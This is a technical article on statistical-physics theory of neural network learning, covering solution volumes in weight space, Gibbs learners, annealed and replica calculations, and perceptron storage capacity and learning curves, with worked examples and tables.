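# What the volume of solutions in weight space predicts about which networks training finds

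## Counting the weight settings that fit the data

The solution volume of a data set is the share of all possible weight settings with which a neural network reproduces every example in that set. Physicists began to calculate such volumes in the late 1980s, with methods they had developed for disordered magnets, and used them to predict how well a network that fits its training data will do on new data. The calculations cover all the networks that fit and leave out the training procedure, such as gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Later writers asked whether volume could also predict which goals an AI system is likely to acquire when many different goals would lead to the same behaviour in training.

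### Networks, weights and errors

The simplest network in this theory is the perceptron. It takes N input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. A layered network passes the outputs of many such units to further units, and the units between input and output are called hidden units. Weight space is the set of all possible settings of the weights.

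Engel and Van den Broeck, in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, train a perceptron with 20 inputs to compare two ten-digit binary numbers, one on the left ten inputs and one on the right. Weights of 512, 256 and so on down to 1 for the left number, and the same values with minus signs for the right, do this perfectly. The training procedure doesn't use this solution. It starts from random weights, goes through a set of randomly chosen examples with their correct answers, and adjusts the weights after each mistake until the network gets every example right. The training error, the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, is then zero. The test error (physicists say generalization error) is the share it gets wrong among all inputs, here about a million. It starts at one half, which is pure guessing, and is already small after a few hundred examples. The weights on the three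 leading digits of each number are enough to classify 15 out of 16 inputs correctly, and training fixes the relation between those weights first.

Theorists usually replace the task with a teacher–student setting, in which a teacher network with fixed weights labels random inputs and a student network has to match the labels. Their overlap r is the inner product of their weight vectors, scaled so that identical vectors have overlap 1. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025) explain in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* that, for a perceptron with random Gaussian inputs, the test error is the angle between the two vectors divided by π, or arccos(r)/π. The load α is the number of examples divided by the number of weights.

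### Volume and entropy

Measuring a share of weight space requires a prior measure, which is a distribution over weights set before any data arrive. Multiplying all of a perceptron's weights by the same positive number leaves its output unchanged, so theorists often fix the length of the weight vector and use a uniform distribution over the resulting sphere. Another common choice makes each weight +1 or −1 with equal probability, so measuring a volume amounts to counting weight settings. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (Mézard, 1989) also mentions weights that can take any value from −1 to 1, and Gaussian weights are common too.

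The version space is the set of weight settings that fit every training example. V(m) is its prior measure after m examples, so V(0) = 1. On the sphere, each example rules out the half-sphere of weights for which the perceptron gives the wrong answer. The first example therefore leaves exactly half of the sphere, and later ones remove parts of what remains.

The number of examples of interest, αN, grows in proportion to the number of weights N. V is therefore a product of about αN factors, most of them well below one, and it shrinks exponentially with N. If every example halved the version space, 1,000 examples would leave a share of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum that grows like N, and dividing by N gives a quantity of ordinary size, the entropy per weight φ, with V ≈ e^(Nφ). *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*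 (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2026) shows that φ lies between −α ln 2 and 0 when a teacher drawn from the prior supplies the labels, because a yes-or-no label carries at most ln 2 units of information.

A second reason to use the logarithm is that the volume depends on the examples in the data set, and its average over data sets can be badly misleading. Suppose each new example leaves either 90% or 10% of the version space, with equal chance. The average factor is one half, so after 100 examples the average volume is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. But a typical data set contains about fifty examples of each sort, which leaves about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. A few rare data sets with far more of the 90% examples account for nearly all of the average. The logarithm of the average volume is called the annealed average. The average of the logarithm is called the quenched average, and it describes the typical data set.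 The annealed value is much easier to compute and is never smaller than the quenched value. To compute the quenched value, physicists use the replica method, which studies several copies of the network on the same data. The method comes from the theory of magnets. It can be applied to networks because, as Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) explain in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, the training data correspond to the frozen irregularities of the material and the weights to the parts that fluctuate.

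### How often a random solution is right

The Gibbs learner is an idealized learner that draws a network at random from the version space, in proportion to the prior measure. Its success on the next example follows from the volumes alone. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, give the argument in two lines. The learner has drawn one of the settings that fit the first m examples. It labels example m+1 correctly exactly when that setting also belongs to the smaller group that fits m+1 examples. The probability of this is the share of the old version space that the new one takes up:

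P(correct on example m+1) = V(m+1) / V(m)

Counting solutions doesn't require a large network, random inputs or a particular architecture. A perceptron with five weights, each +1 or −1, has only 32 possible settings, few enough to check by hand. In this example, the teacher's weights are all +1, so it outputs the majority vote of its five inputs. The student is given four examples whose correct output is +1.

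| Example | Input | Settings that still fit | Chance that a random earlier solution was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 32 | |
| 1 | + + + + + | 16 | 16/32 = 0.50 |
| 2 | + + + + − | 10 | 10/16 ≈ 0.63 |
| 3 | + + + − + | 7 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| 4 | + + − + + | 6 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |

The first example requires at least three positive weights, so 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 settings fit it. The first two examples together require at least three positive weights among the first four and leave the fifth free, so 5 × 2 = 10 settings fit both. The six settings that fit all four examples are the teacher and the five settings with a single −1.

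The chances in the last column rise only because of the inputs chosen. If the next input had two minus signs, just three of the six survivors would get it right. All six have a training error of zero. Over all 32 possible inputs, the teacher makes no errors and each of the other five survivors errs on 37.5%, so the Gibbs learner's test error is about 31%.

Multiplying the entries in the last column gives the solution volume, 6/32. This is also the chance that a setting drawn at random from the prior fits all four examples, so drawing settings until one fits takes 32/6, or about five, draws on average. With thousands of weights and a comparable number of examples, this procedure would not finish in any practical amount of time.

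The volume also limits the expected total number of mistakes. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, considers a Gibbs learner that makes a fresh draw before each example, with a target drawn from the prior. The learner's expected number of mistakes over m examples is at most half the expected value of −log₂ V(m). With N binary weights, that expected value cannot exceed N, so the expected number of mistakes is at most N/2 however long the sequence runs, or 2.5 for the five-weight perceptron.

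### Weight settings and functions

In the five-weight perceptron, all 32 settings compute different functions, which is unusual. In a layered network, exchanging two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the function unchanged. If the units output +1 or −1, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit also leaves it unchanged. A single hidden layer of ten such units has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, combinations of these exchanges and reversals.

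Denker and Wittner (1987) used these rearrangements in one of the earliest treatments of learning as elimination. They imagined a very large number of copies of one network, each with different, fixed weights. Training consists of showing every copy the examples and discarding those that disagree. They sorted the copies into bins by the function each computes, and counted the bins. If an architecture can compute 2^S functions, and each example removes at most about half of the remaining bins, it takes about S examples to leave only one. A network that could compute every yes-or-no function of n binary inputs would have 2^(2ⁿ) bins and would need all 2ⁿ possible examples, leaving no unseen inputs to generalize to. Denker and Wittner concluded that a network should be no more general than its task requires.

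The conclusion depends on counting each function once. Drawing weights at random gives functions unequal chances, and *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990) studied the resulting probability distribution over functions. For example, a perceptron with three continuous weights and inputs of ±1 can compute 14 functions. If one weight is larger in magnitude than the other two combined, the output copies or inverts a single input, which gives six functions. Otherwise the output is a majority vote, with some inputs possibly inverted, which gives the other eight. The six single-input functions are 43% of the total, but they fill exactly half of weight space if the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, and about 65% if the weight vector is uniform on a sphere. If the weights can only be +1 or −1, the perceptron can't compute any of the six.

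The volume depends on the prior measure over the weights as well as on the architecture. A network that can compute every function may still generalize if the functions that fit the data but generalize badly fill little of its weight space. Whether deep networks have such a bias, perhaps towards simple functions, is an empirical question. Rearranging hidden units contributes little to this bias, because it multiplies the volume of nearly every function by the same factor.

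In papers from 1987 and 1988, Elizabeth Gardner studied how many random patterns a network can store. Researchers had previously invented learning algorithms and tested how many patterns each could store. Gardner instead computed the fraction of all networks, measured by volume in weight space, that store a given number of patterns. The limit for the best possible network is the number of patterns at which that fraction vanishes. Mézard, in a paper written as a tribute to her, stressed that the method gives far more than this limit, including the typical number of networks at each level of error and how similar they are to one another. *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* (Shcherbina and Tirozzi, 2001) later proved her formula for the typical volume.

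### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments from volume tend to treat three claims as one: that most solutions generalize, that training finds solutions in proportion to their volume, and that researchers can measure the volume for each kind of objective. Any one of these could be true without the others.

Whether most solutions generalize depends only on the version space. By the ratio above, they do once new examples no longer remove much of its volume. Fitting the training data does not guarantee this. Benatti and colleagues study a perceptron whose output alternates between +1 and −1 as the weighted sum grows. According to their replica calculation, if the output switches rapidly enough, a typical solution classifies every training example correctly but does no better than chance on new ones. At one switching rate, the test error of a typical solution stays at practically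 50% until there are about 3.2 examples per weight, then drops abruptly to 19%. Before the drop, nearly every new example halves the version space, so the entropy is close to its lower limit of −α ln 2.

Calculating volumes cannot establish that training finds solutions in proportion to their volume, because that is a claim about the training algorithm. Haussler and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect practical algorithms to find an "average" solution, but they did not test this. They wanted an alternative to worst-case theory, whose guarantees have to cover even an algorithm that always picks the worst network fitting the data. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017), which argues for bringing back the statistical-physics approach, concedes that a learning algorithm may not find a random point of the version space. In the five-weight perceptron, test error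 depends on the order of the search, even though the data and the volumes stay the same. A search that tries settings with few minus signs first will end at the teacher, with no test error. The same search run in the opposite order will end at one of the other five settings that fit the data, with a test error of 37.5%.

Knowing only where training ended up, one cannot tell whether volume or the learning procedure explains the result. Denker, Schwartz and colleagues (1987), in *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization*, reported that when a network had more resources than its task needed, training did not arrive at the symmetric, local solutions that people seem to prefer. Such solutions may occupy a tiny part of the version space, or the learning procedure may steer away from them. In support of the second explanation, the paper adds that common procedures usually fail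 to keep these solutions stable against small disturbances.

Measuring the volume for each kind of learned objective requires more information than the ratio V(m+1)/V(m) provides. A learned objective is the goal that best describes a trained system's behaviour, including its behaviour on inputs unlike its training data. Two networks with different objectives may agree on every example of the kind used in training, in which case more examples of that kind cannot distinguish them. To measure each objective's share of the volume, a researcher needs a rule that assigns any weight setting to an objective and a way to apply the rule across the version space. For the five-weight perceptron, it is enough to list the six remaining weight settings and check what each does on the inputs left out of training. A network with billions of weights has too many settings to list, and there is no agreed rule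 for determining an objective from the weights.

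## How a count of errors becomes a learning curve

To a first approximation, we can predict the test error of a random solution from the share of weight space at each level of accuracy before training. Let g be a network's accuracy, the probability that it labels a random input correctly, so its test error is ε = 1 − g. The function ρ₀(g) gives the share of the prior measure at each accuracy. It depends on the architecture, the prior measure, the task and the input distribution, but not on any training data.

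### The prior distribution of accuracy

A network with accuracy g fits one random example with probability g, and m independent examples with probability g^m. On average over data sets, m examples therefore multiply the volume at accuracy g by g^m. Networks that are right 90% of the time keep 35% of their volume after ten examples, while networks that do no better than guessing keep 0.1%. Adding up what remains at every accuracy gives the average solution volume, ∫ g^m ρ₀(g) dg. A network drawn at random from the remainder has an expected accuracy of

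G(m) = ∫ g^(m+1) ρ₀(g) dg / ∫ g^m ρ₀(g) dg

The denominator is the average volume after m examples, and the numerator is the average volume after m + 1. The formula is therefore the Gibbs learner's success rate, V(m+1)/V(m), with each volume replaced by its average over data sets. Hertz, Krogh and Palmer derive it in their 1991 textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation*. They call it remarkable that a distribution fixed in advance determines the whole learning curve, which is the expected accuracy as a function of the number of examples. They expect the averaging to be a good approximation as long as the examples are few compared with all possible inputs.

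For the five-weight perceptron with a majority-vote teacher, ρ₀ has only four values. The teacher is always right, and the setting with five minus signs is always wrong. The 15 settings with one or two minus signs are right on 62.5% of inputs, and the remaining 15 are right on 37.5%. After ten random examples, an average of 1.14 of the 32 settings still fit all of them, and the formula gives an expected accuracy of 95%.

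Good networks can be far rarer than this and still soon make up most of the networks that fit the examples. Suppose that one network in a million is perfect and each of the others errs on 20% of inputs. Examples never remove perfect networks, and each example removes on average a fifth of the others that remain, so after m examples the odds in favour of a perfect network are 10⁻⁶/0.8^m.

| Examples | Odds, perfect to imperfect | Perfect share of remaining volume | Expected test error |
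|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| 40 | 1 to 133 | 0.7% | 19.9% |
| 62 | about 1 to 1 | 50% | 9.9% |
| 70 | 6 to 1 | 86% | 2.8% |
| 80 | 57 to 1 | 98% | 0.35% |

The first 40 examples remove 99.99% of the volume but barely change the expected error, because imperfect networks still make up a large majority of what remains. Most of the improvement comes between the 55th example and the 75th. Making perfect networks rarer would add few examples to the number needed. If only one network in a billion were perfect, perfect and imperfect networks would be equally likely after 93 examples.

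The end of the curve depends on ρ₀ close to perfect accuracy. The table has a gap between the perfect networks and the next best, so the error eventually falls exponentially, by about a fifth with each example. Without a gap, the error falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/m. For instance, if every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally common, the integrals give an expected error of exactly 1/(m + 2). More generally, if the share of weight space with an error below ε is ε^d, the expected error is d/(m + d + 1). The exponent d grows with the number of independent ways the weights can depart from the perfect setting, so larger networks of this kind need proportionally more examples to reach the same error.

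### Exhaustive learning

The hard part is finding ρ₀. In *Exhaustive Learning*, Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990) found it by checking every possible setting of the weights in layered networks, which was feasible because the networks were small and their weights were binary. The task was to decide whether the ones in a row of bits form two or more separate clumps. For example, 0110010 has two clumps and 0011110 has one.

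According to Hertz and colleagues, the experiment covered networks with 9 to 11 inputs and compared a learning curve predicted from ρ₀ with one calculated directly. The two curves had the same shape, including an exponential approach to perfect accuracy, but their exact values differed. The textbook attributes the difference to numerical errors that accumulated in the estimate of ρ₀. An exponential approach of some kind was to be expected, because a finite set of networks always has a gap between perfect accuracy and the next best accuracy.

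This is evidence, from one small task, that the average volume can stand in for the volume left by a particular data set. Both curves describe a random draw from the networks that fit the data, so they provide no evidence about training. Hertz and colleagues suggest that if a learning rule favours some regions of weight space, a suitable prior measure could account for part of the effect, though probably not all of it.

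Enumeration soon becomes impossible as networks grow. Researchers have since used sampling to measure a distribution like ρ₀, which physicists call a density of states, for image classifiers. For a large perceptron with a teacher, simple geometry is enough to calculate the distribution.

### Two perceptrons

Suppose that a perceptron with N weights has seen αN examples. Write the prior volume of the settings with error ε as e^(N s(ε)), where s is the entropy per weight. Multiplying by the survival probability (1 − ε)^(αN) gives the average volume that remains at that error:

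average volume at error ε ≈ exp{N [s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε)]}

The entropy s(ε) is large where many weight settings give the same error ε, usually at high error. The term α ln(1 − ε) is a penalty that grows with the error and with the amount of data. Because N multiplies the bracket, a difference of 0.01 in the bracket changes the volume by a factor of about 22,000 in a network with 1,000 weights. Nearly all the remaining volume therefore lies at the error where the bracket is largest.

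For random inputs the angle between student and teacher is πε, so counting settings by error means counting them by angle. If the weights are continuous, the student vectors at a given angle from the teacher form a ring on the sphere, with a radius proportional to sin(πε). In N dimensions the volume of the ring grows roughly as the Nth power of its radius. Leaving out a constant, the entropy is

s(ε) = ln sin(πε)

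If the weights are +1 or −1, the count is of settings that differ from the teacher in a fraction p of their weights. Here p = (1 − cos πε)/2, and the entropy is

s(ε) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The two formulas behave very differently near zero error. For continuous weights, the entropy goes to minus infinity roughly as ln ε, while the penalty is about −αε. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* sets the slope of ln ε − αε, which is 1/ε − α, to zero and finds the peak at ε = 1/α. As α grows, the peak moves towards zero but never reaches it. However much data there is, some vectors are close enough to the teacher to survive, and they have more volume than the vectors that are even closer.

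For ±1 weights, the entropy goes to zero approximately as −(π²/2) ε² ln ε as ε → 0. Very close to the teacher, this is smaller than the penalty αε for any positive α, so hardly any near neighbours of the teacher survive. At ε = 0 the bracket is exactly zero, which corresponds to a single setting, the teacher itself. The only other large group of survivors has a much higher error. For small α the bracket is positive for this group, so it contains exponentially many survivors. The bracket's peak value for the group falls as α grows. It drops below zero at α ≈ 1.448, where the group's error is still about 26%, and the error then falls to zero in a single step.

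The errors below are the ones at which the bracket is largest.

| Examples per weight (α) | Continuous weights | ±1 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 41% |
| 1 | 35% | 33% |
| 1.4 | 32% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 0 |
| 5 | 16% | 0 |
| 10 | 9% | 0 |

The ±1 perceptron has so few wrong settings close to the teacher that fit the data because changing even one weight causes too many errors. With 1,000 weights, there are 1,000 settings that differ from the teacher in one weight, and each gives the wrong output on 2% of inputs. After 1,448 examples, the average number of these settings that still fit the data is about 10⁻¹⁰.

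Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, showed the same contrast in 1990 by calculation and simulation. They also found that the 1/α decline extends from the perceptron to layered networks whose training error varies smoothly with continuous weights.

### How the average volume can mislead

The formula for G(m) uses only ρ₀, but the true learning curve also depends on whether different networks make mistakes on the same inputs.

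Suppose now that all 999,999 imperfect networks in the million compute the same function. The first example on which that function errs removes all of them, which happens on average at the fifth example. After 20 examples, about 99% of data sets leave only the perfect network, but the formula still gives an expected error of 20%. At 62 examples, the imperfect networks hold half of the average volume according to the formula. They do so only because about one data set in a million contains no input that the function gets wrong, and so leaves all 999,999 in place.

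Real cases lie between this and fully independent mistakes. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues note in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that when two functions rarely disagree, one is often more likely to fit all the data if the other does. This effect can be large in the ±1 perceptron. With 1,000 weights and 1.3 examples per weight, the annealed calculation gives an average of about 10²⁰ imperfect settings that fit all the data. But the replica method places the jump to zero error at 1.245 examples per weight, so a typical data set leaves no such settings.

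The average is reliable when no single example has much effect. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, analyzes both perceptrons at high temperature, where each training error makes a weight setting only slightly less likely. The learner then needs correspondingly more examples to learn anything. In the limit of infinite temperature, the annealed calculation becomes exact, and the error still declines gradually for continuous weights but jumps to a lower value for ±1 weights. Biehl also finds that settings with a high error still form a local optimum just beyond the jump, and notes that such states can delay training considerably.

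Both perceptrons have a teacher that the student can match exactly. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, found that when no setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher, neither the high-temperature limit nor the annealed approximation generally predicts the right shape of the learning curve.

### A bound for every network that fits

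The average number of surviving bad functions can be far above the typical number, but it still limits how often any survive. If an average of 0.02 bad functions survive, then at most 2% of data sets leave any bad function. This follows from the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, no matter how the events overlap.

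If a class contains one perfect function and 999,999 functions that each err on 20% of inputs, the average number of bad functions that still fit the data after 80 examples is 10⁶ × 0.8⁸⁰, or about 0.018. So with a probability of at least 98%, only the perfect function fits. At 62 examples the average is close to one, so the bound is useless.

Haussler and colleagues turned this argument into a theory of learning curves by sorting the functions into error shells. The textbook version instead treats every function with an error above some level ε as if its error were exactly ε, although most may be much worse and so much easier to eliminate. If shell j contains Q_j functions with error ε_j, an average of Q_j (1 − ε_j)^m of them fit all m examples. They add up these averages, starting from the shell with the highest error, for as long as the total stays below a small chosen probability δ. With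 probability at least 1 − δ, no function from the shells included in the sum fits the data.

The sum becomes simpler for large networks. Let N and m grow together at a fixed ratio α = m/N, and let s(ε) be an upper bound on 1/N times the logarithm of the number of functions with error ε. On average, at most exp{N [s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε)]} of these functions fit the data, the same expression as before. Let ε* be the largest error at which the bracket is not negative. Above ε*, the expected number of functions that fit the data falls to zero exponentially as N grows. Haussler and colleagues prove that, with probability approaching one, every function that fits the data has an error no higher than ε*, up to an arbitrarily small margin.

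For the ±1 perceptron, ε* drops to zero at 1.448 examples per weight. For perfect learning with N = 1,000 weights, the shell argument requires about 1,450 examples, while the textbook bound requires on the order of N^(3/2), or roughly 32,000. The result covers any algorithm that fits the data, including one that always picks the worst solution available. Above 1.448 examples per weight, the teacher is the only solution left, so the test error is the same whether or not training favors solutions with more volume. The theorem does not imply that a practical algorithm can find the teacher.

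Below the threshold, ε* is only an upper bound on the error, and the choice among solutions matters again. Where s(ε) has several peaks, the bound can fall in several steps. A small peak at intermediate error may never produce a step, because the data have already eliminated its functions by the time they eliminate a larger group with higher error. Haussler and colleagues call this shadowing. They also construct function classes for which the bound is nearly tight, so any general improvement would need more information than the entropy curve.

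The entropy curve depends on the task as well as the network. One example is a learner that can compute any conjunction of N input bits, meaning a function that outputs 1 only if every bit in some chosen group is 1. If the correct answer is always 1, a conjunction of i bits is wrong with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. Each random input sets about half the bits to 0, which rules out every conjunction containing any of those bits. After about log₂ N examples, or about ten for 1,000 bits, only the right answer is left. If the correct answer is always 0, a conjunction of i bits is wrong with probability only 2⁻ⁱ. Long conjunctions are then almost indistinguishable from the right answer, so the bound falls gradually.

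Small imperfections can also shrink or remove sudden drops. When Haussler and colleagues excluded the ±1 settings closest to the teacher, so that the student could no longer match it, the drop in their bound shrank. It vanished once the best remaining setting had an error above about 1.2%. When they added noise to the inputs, the drop vanished at a minimum error of about 2%.

The theory covers only finite classes of functions. With continuous weights there are infinitely many functions, so the sum diverges and the bound gives no information. Rounding the weights formally avoids the problem, since a computer that stores each of N weights in 32 bits can represent at most 2^(32N) settings. But the textbook bound then limits the error only to about 22/α, where α is the number of examples per weight, so it guarantees nothing better than guessing until α reaches about 44.

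## The replica calculation and its results for the perceptron

The replica method estimates the volume that a typical data set leaves, and it works for continuous weights as well as for ±1 weights.

Random labels show how far apart the average and the typical volume can be. Suppose a coin toss decides the correct output for each input, so that there is no rule to learn. Any given weight vector then fits each example with probability one half, and the average volume after αN examples is exactly 2^(−αN), however large α is. But with more than two examples per weight, almost no large data set has a solution (Urbanczik, 2002, *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*), so the few that do account for the whole average.

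### Several copies on the same data

The logarithm of V is hard to average over data sets, but whole-number powers of V are fairly easy. The replica method goes from one to the other. When n is close to zero, Vⁿ = e^(n ln V) is approximately 1 + n ln V, so

⟨ln V⟩ = lim (⟨Vⁿ⟩ − 1)/n as n → 0

where the angle brackets denote an average over data sets.

V is the probability that a weight vector drawn from the prior fits the data, so for a whole number n, Vⁿ is the probability that n vectors drawn separately all fit the same data. These n copies of the network are the replicas. They are independent for any one data set, but averaging over data sets links them, because a data set that leaves a large volume of solutions makes every copy more likely to fit.

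The next step is to average over the inputs. Each copy computes its own weighted sum of a random input. When N is large, the n sums have a joint Gaussian distribution, and their correlations are the overlaps between the copies' weight vectors. The probability that all copies fit an example therefore depends only on these overlaps.

With two copies and random labels, one can do the whole calculation by hand. Two vectors with overlap q give the same output with probability 1 − arccos(q)/π, and the label matches that output half the time. Both copies therefore fit an example with probability ½[1 − arccos(q)/π], which rises from ¼ for unrelated vectors to ½ for identical ones. The share of pairs with overlap q is roughly (1 − q²)^(N/2). Combining the two gives

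⟨V²⟩ ≈ max over q of exp{N [½ ln(1 − q²) + α ln(½ − arccos(q)/2π)]}

The first term is largest at q = 0, because most pairs of vectors are nearly orthogonal. The second is largest at q = 1, because similar vectors tend to fit the same examples. As in the annealed calculation, the saddle-point approximation keeps only the peak of the bracket, because it dominates. At one example per weight, the peak is at q ≈ 0.44, and ⟨V²⟩ is larger than ⟨V⟩² by a factor of about e^(0.147N). This factor would be close to one if V were nearly the same for all data sets.

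With n copies there are n(n − 1)/2 overlaps to choose. The usual assumption, called replica symmetry, is that they all have the same value q at the maximum. n is then an ordinary variable in the formula, so we can set it to a non-integer such as 0.01 and let it go to zero. For n between zero and one, n(n − 1)/2 is negative, and the maximum over q becomes a minimum.

Three of these steps lack a general justification. The formula is derived for whole-number n and may not hold for fractional n. The calculation takes N to infinity before n goes to zero, although the definition requires the opposite order. It also assumes that all the overlaps are equal, which may not be true.

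### The formula for continuous weights

For random labels and weight vectors on a sphere, the result that Gardner first obtained is, in Urbanczik's form,

φ = min over q of { ½[q/(1 − q) + ln(1 − q)] + α ⟨ln H(z√(q/(1 − q)))⟩ }

Here φ is the typical entropy per weight, z is a standard Gaussian random number, H(x) is the probability that another such number exceeds x, and the angle brackets denote an average over z. The value of q at the minimum is the typical overlap between two random solutions for the same data. If the weight vectors have length one, it is also the squared length of the average of all solutions.

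The second term can be understood by treating each solution as the average of all solutions plus a deviation. On a new example, the average contributes −z√q to every solution's weighted sum, and each solution's own deviation adds an amount with standard deviation √(1 − q). H is the fraction of solutions that get the example right, and its logarithm is the change in entropy that the example causes. The factor α appears because there are α examples per weight. The first term comes from the volume of sets of vectors with pairwise overlap q and does not involve the examples.

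At one example per weight, the minimum is at q ≈ 0.59, where φ ≈ −0.856. The logarithm of the average volume, per weight, is −0.693. In a perceptron with 1,000 weights, a typical set of 1,000 random examples leaves about 10⁻³⁷² of the sphere, while the average share is about 10⁻³⁰¹.

### How many random labels a perceptron can store

As α grows, the solutions become more alike and q approaches one. Near q = 1, the first term of the formula grows as 1/[2(1 − q)] and the second falls as −α/[4(1 − q)]. The sum has a finite minimum only when α is below 2, so the storage capacity with continuous weights is two random examples per weight.

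An older counting argument, which Urbanczik credits to Schläfli, gives the same number without replicas. It gives the exact fraction of all possible labelings that a perceptron can reproduce, provided the inputs have no special alignment. With 1,000 weights, the fraction is 98.9% for 1,900 examples, exactly 50% for 2,000, and 1.5% for 2,100. The replica method also applies to problems where no such exact count exists.

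One of these is storage with a margin. Suppose the weighted sum must have the right sign and also a size of at least κ, in units of the standard deviation of the sum on random inputs. Zhong (2023), in *Non-Equilibrium Physics*, derives the capacity α_c from

1/α_c(κ) = ∫ (κ + t)² e^(−t²/2) dt/√(2π), from t = −κ to infinity

The integral is the mean squared amount by which an unrelated weight vector falls short of the margin, counting zero when it meets the margin. Capacity drops quickly as κ rises, from 2 with no margin to 0.96 at κ = 0.5, 0.52 at κ = 1, and 0.20 at κ = 2.

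With ±1 weights, there are 2^N possible settings, and each random example halves the average number that fit all the examples, so the average reaches one at α = 1. In 1989, Krauth and Mézard used the replica method to calculate the typical number, and found that it reaches one at α ≈ 0.833. With 1,000 weights and 900 random examples, the average number of solutions is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but a typical data set has none. Urbanczik shows that most of the gap between 0.833 and 1 follows from the formula for continuous weights, which implies that no set of 2^N points on the sphere can store more than 0.85 random examples per weight.

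### Learning from a teacher

When a teacher supplies the labels, at least one solution always exists. The calculation then involves the overlap q between two random solutions and the overlap r between a random solution and the teacher.

If the teacher comes from the same prior as the students, the two overlaps are equal. Before seeing any data, every weight setting is as likely to be the teacher as the prior measure allows. The data exclude the settings that give a wrong label and reveal nothing to distinguish the rest. The five-weight perceptron had six settings left after four examples, and if all 32 settings were equally likely beforehand, each of the six is now equally likely to be the teacher. The teacher is therefore statistically just another random solution. Benatti and colleagues explain that this symmetry, which physicists call the Nishimori condition, makes the two overlaps follow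 the same distribution on average over data sets. If each overlap settles on a single value in large networks, then r = q, which leaves one unknown. For the ordinary perceptron the formula becomes

φ = max over r of { ½[r + ln(1 − r)] − α ⟨h(p)⟩ }

where p = H(z√(r/(1 − r))) is the fraction of the solutions that output +1 on a new input, and h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) measures how evenly they split. An input that divides the solutions in half costs the full ln 2 of entropy. An input on which nearly all the solutions agree costs almost nothing.

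The Gibbs learner's test error is arccos(r)/π. The Bayes-optimal vote does better by giving each new input the majority answer of all the solutions, weighted by volume. No method that uses only the prior and the data can have a lower expected error. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) gives the vote's error as arccos(r/√q)/π, which is arccos(√r)/π when r = q. Solving the formula for continuous weights gives the errors below, shown next to the annealed estimates from the average volume.

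| Examples per weight (α) | Annealed estimate | Gibbs learner | Bayes-optimal vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 41% | 32% |
| 1 | 35% | 34% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 9% | 6% | 4% |

For large α, the Gibbs error approaches 0.625/α. The annealed estimate of this error, 1/α, has the right form but is 60% too high. The error of the vote approaches 0.44/α, a figure that also appears in *Neural Networks*.

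When errors are small, the Gibbs error is √2 times the error of the vote. The teacher and a random student scatter independently around the average of the solutions, so the squared distance between them is twice the squared distance from the average to the teacher, and small errors are proportional to distance. The vote has the same error as a single perceptron that uses the average weights. *Neural Networks* states that no simple perceptron can implement the optimal classifier, but the difference disappears in large networks, where a new input's weighted sum has a symmetric distribution over the solutions and the majority vote therefore matches the output of the average weights. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, also note that the two predictions coincide for the perceptron.

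With continuous weights, the average of the solutions, rescaled to the right length, is also a solution. Nearly all the volume lies away from it and has an error about 41% higher at large α, so a training method that ended near the average would do better than volume predicts. Some solutions are worse than typical. According to Urbanczik, the error of the worst perceptron that fits all the data still falls as 1/α, but with a larger constant than the Gibbs error.

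For ±1 weights, the typical number of imperfect solutions falls to one at α ≈ 1.245. Below this load, there are exponentially many imperfect solutions, and just below the threshold, a random one misclassifies about 26% of inputs. Above it, the teacher is the only solution for a typical data set, so the test error is zero. The annealed calculation gives 1.448 for this threshold. Barbier and colleagues quote 1.249, but solving the replica formula numerically gives 1.245. The threshold cannot be below 1, because identifying one of 2^N equally likely teachers takes at least N yes-or-no labels.

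### Which of these results are theorems

Mathematicians have now proved most of these predictions by other methods. For continuous weights and random labels, Shcherbina and Tirozzi's proof covers every margin of zero or more. As Huang (2024) explains in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, the proofs for this case depend on convexity. If two weight vectors meet the margin on every example, so does any vector between them once rescaled to full length. If the margin is negative, rescaling can push a weighted sum below it, so the argument fails.

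Weights of ±1 are harder to analyze, because no allowed settings lie between two solutions. Mathematicians call this model the Ising perceptron, after a model of magnets whose elements also take two values. For many years, proofs showed only that the capacity lies strictly between 0 and 1. The standard approach, bounding the average number of solutions and the average of the square of that number, fails here because rare data sets dominate both averages. The center of the solution set varies between data sets, and unusual positions of the center allow enormous numbers of solutions.

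In *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, Ding and Sun (2018) dealt with this by fixing an approximation to the center before averaging. They showed that solutions exist with positive probability at any load below the predicted 0.833, provided that a certain function of one variable has its maximum at zero. Other mathematicians later showed that this probability approaches one. Huang proved that no solutions exist above 0.833, subject to a similar condition on a function of two variables. At the time, the best unconditional upper limit was 0.847.

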